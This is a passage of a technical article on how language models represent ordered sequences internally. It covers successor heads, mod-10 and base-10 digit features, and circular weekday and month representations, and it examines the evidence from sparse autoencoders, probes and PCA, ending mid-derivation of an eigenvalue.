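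The gap has at least two possible explanations. A mixture can be closer to the right token than to any other and still differ from it in a direction that affects the head's output. The head also reads only a small part of its input, since its value matrix compresses 2,048 dimensions into 128, so the index that $P$ recovers from "VII" could be genuine and still lie mostly in directions the head doesn't read. Alternatively, the head may be bad at Roman numerals. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and Batson studied, one component made every Roman numeral suppress all the Roman numerals, so a model may well treat them differently from ordinary numbers. The figure of 0.125 alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. If the head also fails on real Roman-numeral tokens, its failure on the mixtures is little evidence about the split.

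Another limitation is that all these vectors come from isolated tokens. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts in the small open model Llama 3.2 1B did not work well on numbers in ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. A split that is perfect for the bare word "February" may likewise be less clean for "February" in the middle of a paragraph.

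The index also doesn't have to appear as a line when the tokens are plotted. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) looked for such a line in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a later open model, by applying PCA to three ordered sets. For the digits 0 to 9, rank correlated at about 0.81 with position along the second component. For the months, the correlation was only 0.41. The paper attributes the difference to the months being cyclic, which makes their order less linear. With only twelve months, a correlation of 0.41 would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so it is very weak evidence that the months lie on a line. It isn't evidence against a shared index either, because PCA finds whatever varies most, whereas $P$ was fitted to find the index. Feucht and colleagues found better support for a shared index in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which treats August as 8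 when counting forward from it.

### One feature for each last digit

The projections show that an index can be extracted, but not what form it takes. Gould and colleagues found a set of features that encode the last digit of the index, rather than a single direction along which the vectors move further with each item. With a single direction, a successor head would only have to push the vectors a little further along it. They report such last-digit features in models of different architectures and sizes.

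A sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of the first layer's MLP decomposes the vector for a token such as "47" into a sum $h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots$, where each $d_m$ is a dictionary entry and $h_m$ is the amount of that entry in the sum.

The next step was to find each token's *most important feature*, the dictionary entry that matters most for the successor head's output on the correct logit. For "47", that is the logit of "48". The linearity of the OV circuit helps again, because each entry adds its own contribution, $h_m\,W_U W_{OV}\,d_m$, to the logits.

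The researchers then grouped the tokens by the last digit of their index. The groups cut across sequences, as these examples show.

| Last digit of index | Numerals | Months | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 11, 21, 31 | January, November | A, K, U |
| 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32 | February, December | B, L, V |
| 3 | 3, 13, 23, 33 | March | C, M, W |
| 7 | 7, 17, 27, 37 | July | G, Q |

On average, 58.5 percent of the tokens in a group had the same most important feature. The mod-10 features got their name because one direction, $f_7$, goes with indices ending in 7, another, $f_8$, with indices ending in 8, and so on. The high share is meaningful because different groups have different top features. If one feature came first for every token, the share would be high in every group regardless of the index.

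A share of 58.5 percent is far more than one would expect if the dictionary's many entries had no connection to last digits. For about two tokens in five, though, some other entry mattered most. An SAE may split one of the model's features into several entries, which would lower the share for a reason unrelated to the model itself. Or the head may mainly use something other than the last digit for those tokens.

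### A linear probe and single neurons

An SAE can have quirks from its training, so it helps to look for the same features with another method. Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the last digit of the index from the same vectors. The probe learns ten directions, one for each digit, which can be compared with the ten SAE features. Their average cosine similarity was 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

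An angle of 45 degrees, or a cosine of about 0.71, is close in a space of 2,048 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. That comparison overstates the closeness a little, since the probe and the SAE learned from the same activations, which don't fill the whole space. But even if the activations varied in only 20 dimensions, random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.2. The two methods had different objectives and found overlapping but not identical directions.

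The probe also correctly classified 94 of 102 tokens from sequences it was not trained on, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. This result is more persuasive than the cosine, because letters and months are not written with digits. "Q" is the 17th letter, but nothing in its spelling connects it with "7" and "17". A probe can put them in the same class only if the model's vectors share something that reflects their positions in their sequences.

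The second check looks at single neurons, so it needs no training. Some have activations that repeat with period 10 as the numeral increases. For example, a neuron might be strongly active at 7, 17, 27 and 37, and much less active in between. Dictionary and probe directions come from an optimisation procedure, whereas neurons are part of the network itself, so finding the same period in neurons makes it harder to dismiss the mod-10 features as an artefact of the SAE.

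### Changing "fifth" into "seventh"

If $f_5$ and $f_7$ really encode last digits, exchanging one for the other should change a token's index and leave its sequence alone. Gould and colleagues tested this with vector arithmetic. Start with the vector for "fifth", subtract some of $f_5$, and add the same amount of $f_7$:

$$x' = x_{\text{fifth}} - k f_5 + k f_7.$$

The new vector should stand for "seventh", so the successor head should output "eighth", because it increments its input. The unaltered token would produce "sixth", while an output of "8" would have the right index but belong to another sequence.

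The amount $k$ matters, as we can see by writing out the head's output:

$$W_U W_{OV}\,x' = W_U W_{OV}\,x_{\text{fifth}} + k\,W_U W_{OV}\,(f_7 - f_5).$$

The first term favours "sixth", so the second must be large enough to outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term gives "sixth" a logit of 4 and "eighth" a logit of 1, and that each unit of $k$ lowers "sixth" by 1 and raises "eighth" by 1. With $k = 1$ the logits are 3 and 2, so the answer is still "sixth". With $k = 2$ they are 2 and 3, and the answer changes to "eighth". If $k$ is very large, the edit may outweigh everything else in the vector, including the information that the token is an ordinal.

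When the added index was larger than the original, the arithmetic succeeded 53 percent of the time for months and 89 percent for the numbers from 20 to 29. Random guessing would succeed about 8 percent of the time for months and 10 percent for the ten numbers. If the edit had no effect, the head would keep giving the successor of the original token, and the success rate would be close to zero. So the features influence the head's output, which the probe and neuron results could not establish. The method worked less well for moves to an earlier item, and it also had problems with weekdays, January and December.

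Some of the difference between 53 and 89 percent may come from the features themselves. The numbers from 20 to 29 share a tens digit, so the last digit is enough to identify each one. But there are 12 months, so a move to November (month 11) uses the same $f_1$ as a move to January, and a move to December (month 12) uses the same $f_2$ as a move to February. The rest of the vector would have to distinguish the two months in each pair, and in the edited vector the rest still comes from the original month. This can't explain all the failures, because the months from January to October have ten different last digits.

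### Does the period of 10 come from the choice of tokens?

An SAE can only find patterns in its training data, and most of the training tokens for this one were numbers. Written numbers are in base 10, so the repeating last digit is perhaps the most conspicuous regularity among a few hundred of them. An SAE trained on such a set might learn entries for last digits even if the index that months and letters share had some other form. On this objection, the period of 10 reflects the researchers' list of tokens and is very weak evidence about successor heads.

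Results from other sequences suggest that the mod-10 features don't just represent the last digits of numerals. The probe also classifies letters and months correctly, and exchanging two of the features can change one month into another. The single neurons also have a period of 10 whatever tokens the SAE was trained on, although the researchers could observe this only by running through numbers.

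Gould and colleagues also trained probes for other moduli for comparison. A mod-7 probe would put 1, 8 and 15 in the same class. If the vectors encoded each index in full detail, all moduli, including 10, should be about equally easy to read. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) write that the earlier work found that 10 seemed particularly important but did not look beyond the last digit.

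Levy and Geva made a broader comparison in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each base from 2 to 14, they trained probes to read every digit of a number written in that base, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 for training and 200 for testing. A number counted as correct only if all its digits were. In base 10, the average accuracy was 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. It was much lower in every other base, usually no more than 0.2, though base 5 did better than most. Every base used the same numbers, so the choice of numbers does not explain the high accuracy in base 10. Requiring every digit to be correct puts small bases at a disadvantage, because a number below 2,000 can have eleven digits in base 2. But such a number has at most three digits in base 13, compared with four in base 10, and accuracy in base 13 was still far lower.

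Spelling doesn't seem to explain the result either. Mistral 7B tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, so a code based on digits would be unsurprising there. But Llama 3 8B has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, and nothing in the token for "375" indicates that it contains a 7.

This work also suggests that the mod-10 features are one part of a longer code for numbers. The probes recovered the tens and hundreds digits as well as the units, and each digit had its own set of directions. The tens digit would then distinguish 7 from 17. Llama's mistakes are consistent with this. When Levy and Geva asked it to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the others right. A model that represented numbers only by their size would more often miss by 1 or 2.

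Levy and Geva also changed Llama's internal representation of one digit by 5 on prompts such as "375+0=", so that 375 should become 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15 percent of the time for the hundreds and units digits and 10 percent for the tens, compared with 0.1 percent for a random replacement. About half of all answers were closer to the intended number than an error of one in the altered digit would be. The digit representations evidently affect the model's answer, but because the exact success rate was only 10 to 15 percent, the model may also represent the same number in other ways, as Levy and Geva accept.

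### The same period in the training text

One version of the objection remains whichever tokens are chosen for an SAE, because the text that models learn from itself has a period of 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this period in counts of how often each number occurs in a training corpus, presumably because people write round numbers so often. They also found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined. The mod-10 features may therefore merely record that some numbers are more common than others.

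They probably do more than that, because a pattern that repeats every ten numbers isn't enough to make last digits readable. On an ordinary number line from 0 to 99, for example, the numbers ending in 7 have an average position of 52, and those ending in 8 have an average of 53. These differences between averages are enough to produce a period of 10. But the numbers ending in 7 are spread over the whole line, at 7, 17, 27 and so on, so no linear probe could separate them from the rest. To be separable, numbers with the same last digit have to lie close together compared with the distance between groups.

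To test the difference, Fu and colleagues trained several types of model, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network, although these had an even stronger period of 10. The probe also failed on the raw frequencies.

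In one version of the training text, they replaced every number with another drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, so common numbers stayed common but no longer appeared in sensible places. A transformer trained on this text still had the period of 10 in its embeddings, but the probe's score for the last digit fell to chance. Swapping the numbers of one passage with those of another, which broke the link between numbers and the words around them, also lowered the score considerably. So the groups that a probe can read depend on what appears around the numbers in the text, and the frequency of round numbers alone can't produce them.

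These experiments concern numerals, and extending their results to months and weekdays would require further evidence. Štefánik and colleagues compared number embeddings across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found them arranged similarly, with complete agreement on the 63 strongest periods. They did not find this agreement in other words and word pieces the models shared.

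## Circular features: what they are and how they are detected

If the months are numbered in order, January is eleven places from December, so a model that treats the step from December to January like any other needs more than each month's number. Engels and colleagues found circular representations that could serve this purpose. They also proposed a definition of when a circle counts as a single feature, and a way to search for such features without choosing a topic in advance.

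### Why the week does not fit on a line

Suppose the days lie on a line, one unit apart, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. Alternatively, suppose they lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, where the straight-line distance between two days $k$ steps apart is $2\sin(\pi k/7)$. These are the distances from Monday:

| From Monday to | On the line | On the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.87 |
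| Wednesday | 2 | 1.56 |
| Thursday | 3 | 1.95 |
| Friday | 4 | 1.95 |
| Saturday | 5 | 1.56 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.87 |

On the circle, all neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, Sunday and Monday included, and the farthest days are 1.95 apart.

The days of the week can't be placed on a line, in any order, so that every step from one day to the next covers the same nonzero distance $d$, to the right or to the left. The seven steps would have to add up to zero, because they end where they began, but an odd number of steps of $+d$ and $-d$ can't add up to zero. For the months, twelve such steps can add up to zero, but they visit at most seven places, so some months would have to share a place.

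If the steps between days may differ in length, the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday keeps consecutive days within two places of each other, but it puts Wednesday closer to Saturday than to Thursday.

A second dimension solves this and makes the days easier to tell apart. Each day on the circle is the farthest point in its own direction, so a threshold on one weighted sum can separate it from the other six, whereas on a line this works only for the two days at the ends.

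Equal steps alone don't require a circle. In six dimensions, seven points can all be equally far from one another. Monday is then as close to Thursday as it is to Tuesday, so the distances don't reflect the order of the days.

### When two dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function $\mathbf{f}$ that assigns a point in $d_f$ dimensions to each input in some set. The feature is active on that set. An ideal weekday ring would be active on weekday tokens and have the values

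$$\mathbf{f}(t) = \bigl(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\bigr),$$

with $k = 0$ for Monday and $k = 6$ for Sunday.

By this definition alone, any two unrelated one-dimensional features would make a two-dimensional one. To exclude such pairs, the researchers ask whether a rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and a shift $\mathbf{c}$ can split the feature into two parts:

$$\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}).$$

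The feature is *reducible* if some choice of $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ gives parts that meet either of two conditions. It is *separable* if the parts are statistically independent,

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}),$$

so that knowing one part gives no information about the other. It is a *mixture* if

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}), \qquad 0<w<1,$$

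where the two terms cover different points. The symbol $\delta(\mathbf{b})$ means that $\mathbf{b}$ is exactly zero, so for a share $w$ of the inputs the feature leaves at least one dimension unused. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

Noisy activations never meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no test with two numbers. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations:

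$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_{\mathbf{R}}\, I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}).$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. A value near zero means that the feature can be split into two independent features.

The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\ \mathbb{P}\Bigl(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\Bigr).$$

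In a two-dimensional plot, this amounts to placing a narrow straight band where it covers as many points as possible. $M_\epsilon$ is the share of points it covers. The band's width depends on $\epsilon$, which was 0.1, and on how far the points typically lie from the band's centre line. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

### Latitude, dog breeds and weekdays

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. The two describe different things, and we can infer little about a place's longitude from its latitude. They still depend on each other slightly because land is unevenly distributed. For example, a town at 45 degrees south can only be in South America or New Zealand. Under the exact definition, that dependence would make latitude and longitude not separable, which is a good reason to measure degrees of separability.

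The paper uses dog breeds as an example of a mixture. Suppose a model has one direction for each of 100 equally common breeds. A token that names a breed has a value of one along that breed's direction and zero along the other 99. A band around zero on the poodle direction then contains every breed except poodles, so $M_\epsilon$ is 0.99.

If each weekday likewise had its own direction, a band could cover six of the seven days, and $M_\epsilon$ would be 6/7, or 0.86. If the days instead lay at the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band could cover at most two corners, for an index of 2/7, or 0.29. The separability index $S$ of a perfect heptagon is 1.95 bits. For GPT-2's weekdays, in the plane where their circle is clearest, Engels and colleagues measured an $M_\epsilon$ of 0.475 and an $S$ of 0.95 bits. Both are far from the heptagon's values, though the mixture index is closer to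 0.29 than to 0.86. Some days may be more common than others, and weakly active tokens lie closer to the centre of the plot. Either would let a band cover more points.

Under the strict definition, a perfect heptagon is reducible, because a line through two corners contains exactly two sevenths of the points, which makes the feature a mixture. If the clusters have any width, no share of the points lies exactly on a line, and the feature counts as irreducible. The strict definition is therefore of little use for tight clusters, and the case for irreducibility depends on the two indices. Engels and colleagues accept that these indices give a degree of reducibility that may be subjective.

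### One feature or seven?

In the GPT-2 plots, the days form clusters at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. One could describe this as a single circular feature or as seven features that happen to lie in a plane.

Treating the days of the week as seven separate features leaves out how their directions are arranged, even though each weekday token names exactly one day and a separate detector can pick out each one. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order of the days is more interesting than their similarity or their shared plane. If someone shuffled the seven directions so that Thursday lay between Monday and Tuesday, each detector would still respond to the same tokens, and a list of the seven detectors would be just as accurate. But a later layer that moved forward one day by rotating the plane 51 degrees would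 get the wrong day.

Whether to describe the circle as one feature therefore depends on whether the model uses the circular arrangement. In Mistral 7B, moving a point around the circle changes the model's answers to sums with weekdays, and the points for phrases about the early or late part of a day lie closer to the neighbouring day, so one feature seems the better description. GPT-2 can't do these sums, so the question is more open there.

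### From dictionary entries to a ring

Engels and colleagues start their search from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE could use two entries to represent a circle, one for each axis, but both would have to be active at almost every point, which training penalises. With more entries, the SAE can spread them around the circle and use only those near the current point.

The researchers confirmed this on artificial data. They trained an SAE with ten entries on points from a single circle. The entries spread out around the circle, and their positions changed when the researchers repeated the training. They also trained a 64-entry SAE on a mixture of two circles in perpendicular planes. Grouping its entries by direction recovered both circles almost exactly.

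For language models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary entries, and group entries that point in similar directions.
2. Run many activations through the SAE and rebuild each one using only the entries from one group. Skip any activation for which none of these entries is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations, then look at the plots or compute the two indices.

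Removing the other entries matters because an activation at "Monday" also contains information about the rest of the sentence, and that information could hide a small circle.

The GPT-2 dictionary came from layer 7 and had about 25,000 entries, which the researchers sorted into 1,000 clusters. Mistral 7B's dictionary had 65,536 entries, too many for the same algorithm, so they linked each entry to the two most similar to it, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated every connected set as a cluster. This rule suits a ring because it can group days that aren't similar to each other. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle and had no other component, neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62 and days two steps apart would have one of −0.22. Monday and Wednesday would then end up in the same cluster only because both link to Tuesday. When the cut-off was too low, everything merged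 into one giant cluster, and when it was too high, the weekdays were split between clusters.

### What the search found

Engels and colleagues found the GPT-2 loops in layer 7. The loops for days and months were clearest along the second and third principal components, and the loop for twentieth-century years was clearest along the third and fourth. The first component mostly reflected how strongly the entries were active. Stronger activations also lay farther from the centre of the circle, so the researchers describe the whole shape as more like a cone.

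In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, researchers found circles for days and months but not for years. The circles also included tokens for "weekend", which lay between Saturday and Sunday, and for the seasons, which lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. A simple ordered list of the days or months would have no obvious place for these tokens.

The researchers averaged each index over several planes and ranked all 1,000 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$ to see how unusual the GPT-2 clusters were. They also ranked the clusters by each index separately and took the better of each cluster's two positions.

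| GPT-2 cluster | Rank by product | Rank by better position |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 9 | 8 |
| Years | 15 | 12 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |

All three are in the top 3 percent by the product. But the researchers had already picked them by eye after inspecting about 500 clusters, so the ranking supports their choice but isn't an independent discovery. A high score doesn't mean that a cluster is a circle. Clusters for "such" and "B" are also among the top eleven, and a crescent or a filled triangle could score high on both indices. The months, which form a clear circle, drop to 105th in the second ranking.

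Engels and colleagues looked at roughly 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B and found no other clear cases. They do not know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them. Apollo Research suspects a streetlight effect, in which people find what is easiest to see. A circle is visible in a two-dimensional plot, and earlier work on modular addition had prepared researchers to look for one.

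### How the size of the dictionary changes the picture

The number of weekday entries depends heavily on the size of the SAE. In a set of GPT-2 SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, the smallest has a single weekday entry, which responds to all seven days. The largest has ten, of which three respond to every day and seven respond to one day each. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger SAE replaces one broad entry with several narrower ones.

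The broad entry lies near the average of all the weekday entries, so on a plot it is close to the middle of the ring. It can indicate that a token is a weekday, but an SAE with only this entry would reconstruct every weekday along the same direction. A researcher who used only the 768-entry dictionary would therefore miss the ring even if the model had a perfect one. In larger dictionaries, the single-day entries lie around the ring, and entries for the same day from SAEs of different sizes lie close together.

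The split from one entry to seven is a difference between dictionaries, and the activations are the same whichever SAE a researcher applies to them, so the split doesn't show that the model has seven features. Where splitting stops may be more informative. If the activations filled a smooth circle evenly, a larger dictionary could keep dividing it into shorter arcs, whereas splitting seven tight clusters any further would achieve little. The largest dictionary has exactly seven single-day entries, despite being 128 times the size of the smallest. This is weak evidence for separate clusters, because entries can also split by context.

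Months split much as days do, but years do not. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few entries for single years, and most entries respond to a range of years or to the beginnings and ends of decades. PCA on the single-year entries alone separates a few years of this century and none of the last century. Adding the multi-year entries arranges the years in order around a curve, so whether a ring appears can depend on which entries a researcher includes.

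Whether a circular feature is found can also depend on the clustering method. One alternative reduces all the dictionary directions to two dimensions and looks for dense regions. In a GPT-2 SAE, this method finds the entries for years but not those for weekdays or months.

### Rings spread over many entries

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent curved shapes in general, which they call manifolds. In the simplest case, *capture*, a small fixed group of entries spans the whole shape, as two axes span a circle. In *shattering*, different entries cover different parts of the shape and are almost never active together, as when each day has its own entry. In *dilution*, which lies between the two, many entries overlap and no small group is enough to rebuild the shape.

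They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many entries it took to rebuild each shape. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the SAEs were spreading each shape across many entries. Even so, when they coloured the space around the weekday ring by the most active entry, each day had its own distinct region. For calendar years, most SAEs had some entries that were active for every tenth year and others that carried information about the decade, much like the digit features for numbers.

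These results raise doubts about grouping entries by direction. If two entries capture a circle as its axes, they are at right angles and have a cosine of zero. If entries shatter it, those on opposite sides point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the top three entries for days, colours and temperature. Cosine similarity did not separate the three groups. The clearest separation came from two measures based on when entries are active: the conditional probability that one is active given another, and the couplings of an Ising model. This model, borrowed from physics, assigns a probability to each pattern of active and inactive entries:

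$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr),$$

with $s_i = 1$ if entry $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often an entry is active overall. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two entries tend to be active together, and a negative one that they exclude each other. Entries for Monday and Tuesday should have a strongly negative coupling, whereas unrelated entries should have one near zero. For rare entries, the difference is hard to measure. Two unrelated entries that are each active on one token in 5,000 would coincide only once in 25 million tokens.

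Cosine similarity did find the weekday cluster in GPT-2, and this comparison doesn't overturn that result, because it used only nine entries, from a different model and layer. But it means that failing to find a ring by cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model has none. The newer method has not replaced cosine similarity for finding weekdays. When Bhalla and colleagues ran the newer method without labels, they reported finding known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which did not include weekdays.

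### Starting from the labels

Supervised methods avoid the clustering problem, because the researchers already know which day or date each activation belongs to. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, test several shapes against each other. They choose a shape, calculate how far apart the items would be on it, and look for a linear projection $W$ of the activations that reproduces those distances. If $y$ runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the distance on a circle is

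$$d(y_i,y_j)=2\sin\bigl(\pi\min(\delta_{ij},\,1-\delta_{ij})\bigr), \qquad \delta_{ij}=|y_i-y_j|.$$

For a line, it is simply $\delta_{ij}$. For unordered clusters, it is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. The researchers then measure the mismatch, called stress, on activations that they did not use to fit the projection:

$$\text{stress}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\|W x_i-W x_j\|-d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

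The prompts gave dates for three people's actions and contained a question, such as who had acted first. A circle fitted the dates best in every model except the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, where a variant of the circle made of discrete steps fitted best. When the question was about the season, clusters fitted best at the end of the prompt. The shape therefore depends partly on the task, and it can change from a circle at one token to clusters at another.

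Candidate shapes often had such similar scores that Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to separate them. The researchers suggest that a model may have several valid representations of the same dates. The method can also compare only the shapes that researchers choose to include.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses a probe that learns which quantity to predict, so no shape has to be chosen in advance. For a year $z$, the probe finds the function $f(z)$ that the activations predict best, then the next-best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each function gets an $R^2$ on held-out examples, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In Llama 2-7b, the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books produced several such functions, and the activations predicted some of them better than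 the date itself. Together, these functions roughly separated the decades.

Modell did not test weekdays, but the method would suit them. Seven days allow at most six independent functions. Only two of these, the sine and cosine, should score well if the days formed a plain circle, whereas all six should if each day had its own direction. A function could score well even if it occupied only a small part of the activation, because the score shows only how easy the function is to read.

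A plain circle may be too simple a description. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry (2026)* reports that the days and months have structure beyond a flat circle. The ring of months also undulates along the third principal component, which a plot of only the first two components can't show.

### How a search can produce a circle

A search through many plots can turn up the days of the week in order around a circle by chance. Seven points scattered at random around a centre can follow one another in 720 different orders, and two of these, clockwise and anticlockwise, put the days in calendar order. About one random plot in 360 would therefore show the days in perfect order. The first four principal components give six planes to plot, which raises the chance of finding such a plot to about one in 60. Searching ten planes in each of 32 layers would raise it to about 59 percent if the plots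 were independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but a single ring of weekdays from such a search would still be poor evidence of a circular feature.

The order of the months is much less likely to be a coincidence. The chance that twelve random points appear in calendar order is about one in 20 million, too low for any realistic search to find that order by luck. Engels and colleagues found both ordered months and ordered days in two models, so coincidence is a very poor explanation of their circles.

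A sequence that never wraps around can also look like a ring. When items change gradually along a sequence, PCA often produces waves. The first component goes from high to low, the second goes down and back up, and the third has one more turn. If these are exact cosine waves, plotting the second against the third gives a loop whose two ends cross. The middle two thirds of the sequence then appear to form a closed ring, even though the first and last items are unrelated. This effect could partly explain the loop of years in GPT-2. Comparing distances in the full activation space can help check for a true ring, on which Sunday should be about as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday.

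Using labels to find a circle carries another risk. As with the maps for index and sequence, there are far fewer items than dimensions, so a linear map could produce a circle even with the days in the wrong order. Testing the map on new sentences does little to rule this out, because they contain the same seven days. To limit overfitting, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting a circle. This helps more with months than with days. If the days' average activations were assigned to points on a circle in random order, a linear map from five dimensions would still account for 83 percent of the variation in those positions, on average. For months, it would account for 45 percent.

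A fairer test would be to refit the circle with the days in many shuffled orders and measure how much better the real order fits. Another would be to fit the circle to six days and check whether the seventh falls into the gap. Tiblias and colleagues used a related control for durations, for which they tested a line. To check whether the shape was real, they fitted the line once to the true durations and once to randomised labels. On their scale, where higher means a better fit, the true labels scored between 2.2 and 2.6 and the random ones about 0.5. To test whether the model depends on the subspaces their method had found in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they added noise to them. Accuracy fell, even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

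### Is a circle a non-linear feature?

An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues started an argument over whether circular features are non-linear. People had usually stated the linear representation hypothesis as the claims that each feature lies along a single line and that an activation is a sum of a few such features. A circle of weekdays conflicts only with the first of these claims.

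The objection to "non-linear" is that the circle lies in an ordinary plane. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are the axes of that plane, the weekday part of an activation is

$$\cos\theta\;\mathbf{u} + \sin\theta\;\mathbf{w},$$

which is a sum of two directions. A linear probe can read the cosine and the sine separately. PCA, SAEs and linear probes are all linear tools, and all of them find the ring. None of them would find a feature that a model encoded only in the length of a vector, for example, which would be non-linear in a much stronger sense.

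Engels and colleagues agreed. They now call the features linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. The title of the published paper accordingly says "one-dimensionally linear". Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum but allows each term to have several dimensions:

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \sum_i \mathbf{V}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i(t),$$

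where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is an irreducible feature and the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ places it in the model's activation space, nearly at right angles to the others.

The dispute was therefore mostly about words, but the curve matters in practice. When values lie along a straight line, the point halfway between two of them represents the value in between, but when the days lie on a circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is close to the centre, far from every day. Steering a model from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday requires moving around the circle, and repeatedly adding one fixed vector can't do that.

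## Why days and months form circles: the statistics of text

GPT-2 arranges the days and months in circles although it can't count with them, so such circles can form without modular addition. A simpler source may be how often words occur near one another in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that these co-occurrence statistics are enough to produce a circle in simple models of word meaning, and present evidence that the result carries over to language models.

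### From word counts to coordinates

The argument begins with an assumption about text. Some months are more common than others, but once we allow for that, the assumption is that two months occur together with a frequency that depends only on the interval between them. January and February would then go together as strongly as June and July, or as December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and write it as

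$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij}),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ within the same short stretch of text, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, and $d_{ij}$ is the interval, counted in the shorter direction around the year.

The argument also needs a link between these frequencies and the vectors a model learns. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec provide one. They give each word a single fixed vector and learn it only from which words occur near which others. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that these vectors approximately factorise the matrix

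$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a pair that occurs together three times as often as that gets an entry of 1. To a good approximation, the coordinates of the word vectors come from the matrix's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by the matrix only scales it by a constant, the eigenvalue. Each leading eigenvector supplies one coordinate of a word's vector, which is the word's number in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

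If text has this symmetry, the arrangement of the months depends on the eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries depend only on the interval between two months. For a closed cycle, those eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

### Seven days, worked through

Suppose each day of the week has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with those two steps away and 0.1 with those three steps away. These numbers are invented, but they fall with distance as real co-occurrence does. We can give each day an angle $\theta$, with neighbouring days $\varphi = 360°/7 \approx 51.4°$ apart, and test the pattern in which each day has the value $\cos\theta$.

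Multiplying the pattern by the matrix replaces each day's value with a weighted sum of all seven values. The two days $k$ steps away, with similarity $c_k$, together contribute

$$c_k\bigl[\cos(\theta+k\varphi)+\cos(\theta-k\varphi)\bigr] = 2c_k\cos(k\varphi)\,\cos\theta.$$

This is the day's own value, $\cos\theta$, times a factor that is the same for every day. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is

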